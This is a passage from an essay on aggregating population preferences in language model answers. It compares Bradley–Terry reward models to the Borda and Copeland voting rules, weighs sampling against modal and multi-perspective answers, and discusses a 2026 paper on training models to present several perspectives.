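| A | 40% | – | 40% | 40% |
| B | 35% | 60% | – | 75% |
| C | 25% | 60% | 25% | – |

Of the three options, A wins under plurality rule but would lose a direct contest with either of the others, and B would beat both A and the third option. A survey that asks only for people's favourite can't show the results of these direct contests, and neither can a model that reproduces the survey perfectly.

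Preference training uses comparisons, and it corresponds to a different voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule, which scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Here B scores 67.5%, C 42.5% and A 40%, so A, the most common answer, comes last. If developers keep only the majority's preference on each pair, they get the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins, and B comes first again. The Borda rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable, and critics say this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

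The comparison with voting has limits. Gibbard's theorem is about whether voters have a reason to misstate their preferences. When a model speaks for a population, often nobody has voted, and the main danger is that the model has misjudged what people think. Sampling doesn't correct that error. If the model estimates B's support at half its true level, it will give B as its answer half as often as it should.

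A chatbot also answers far more often than a town elects a mayor. If the town chooses its mayor by random dictatorship, C's supporters get either everything or nothing, whereas a model that samples its answers for a million users will show C to about 100,000 of them. This is closer to proportional representation, in which a party with 10% of the votes gets about 10% of the seats. A lottery that seems reckless for one large decision may therefore be a sensible way to simulate many small ones.

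The reported distribution resembles a published vote count rather than a voting rule, because it leaves open what should follow from the votes.

### Advising one user on a contested question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. The most common answer would be the same for everyone who asks, but the user isn't a random member of the public and might have the circumstances that lead a minority of people to choose differently.

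Sampling would show each view to a share of users that matches its share of the population. But each user sees only one sampled answer and can't tell it from a considered one. A user who asks again may get the opposite advice. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that models already tend to give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this affects people's judgement.

Faithful sampling would also repeat harmful views as often as people hold them. If 2% of a population believe in a dangerous home remedy, a model with a million users would recommend it to about 20,000 of them. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the answers to reasonable ones. That would help, but somebody would have to decide what is reasonable, and the answers would no longer match the population.

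A commenter in the forum discussion of mode collapse made a similar case against sampling. If a user asks whether something is true and the model assigns it a probability of 80%, the intended behaviour is to answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" to 80% of users and "no" to the rest. The commenter thought people usually want this from an assistant, but also favoured offering a separate model that samples.

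"Probably" is as consistent as the modal answer, a plain "yes", but it is more like a one-word report of the distribution. The example concerns uncertainty about a fact, so it doesn't apply directly to questions on which people disagree. For those, the closest equivalent would be something like "Most people would say yes, but many wouldn't, and here is why."

The same commenter also raised a point in favour of variety. Preference training scores each response separately, but people may reasonably care about the range of responses because the model talks to many people at once. A million people given the same verdict on care homes might think more alike than they otherwise would. Sampling would prevent this by giving some users a verdict the model considers less likely to be right. A gentler solution is to give every user several views and the reasons for them.

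Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, argue for answers that present several perspectives, because spelling out the reasons for a disagreement makes an answer more transparent and lets users choose the perspective closest to their own values. They used GRPO to train small models to list perspectives and then summarise them. The reward was higher when the list covered more of a set of reference perspectives, and lower when the model repeated itself. On a test of how well answers captured the reference perspectives, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 46.7 after this training, compared with 27.2 for the untrained version when explicitly instructed to give several perspectives.

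This reward gives equal credit for every perspective, however few people hold it, so it could encourage false balance. The training data may add to the problem, because Fu and colleagues used another language model to make sure that every situation had at least five distinct perspectives, including any situations on which nearly everyone agrees. A model trained this way might learn to give five perspectives on every topic.

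Adding the shares would correct that impression, but they deserve less prominence in advice than in a report on public opinion. If 60% of people would choose a care home, the user still doesn't know whether this parent would be happy in one. It would be more useful to know how many families in a similar position later regretted their choice. That is a distribution over a different population, and it answers a different question.
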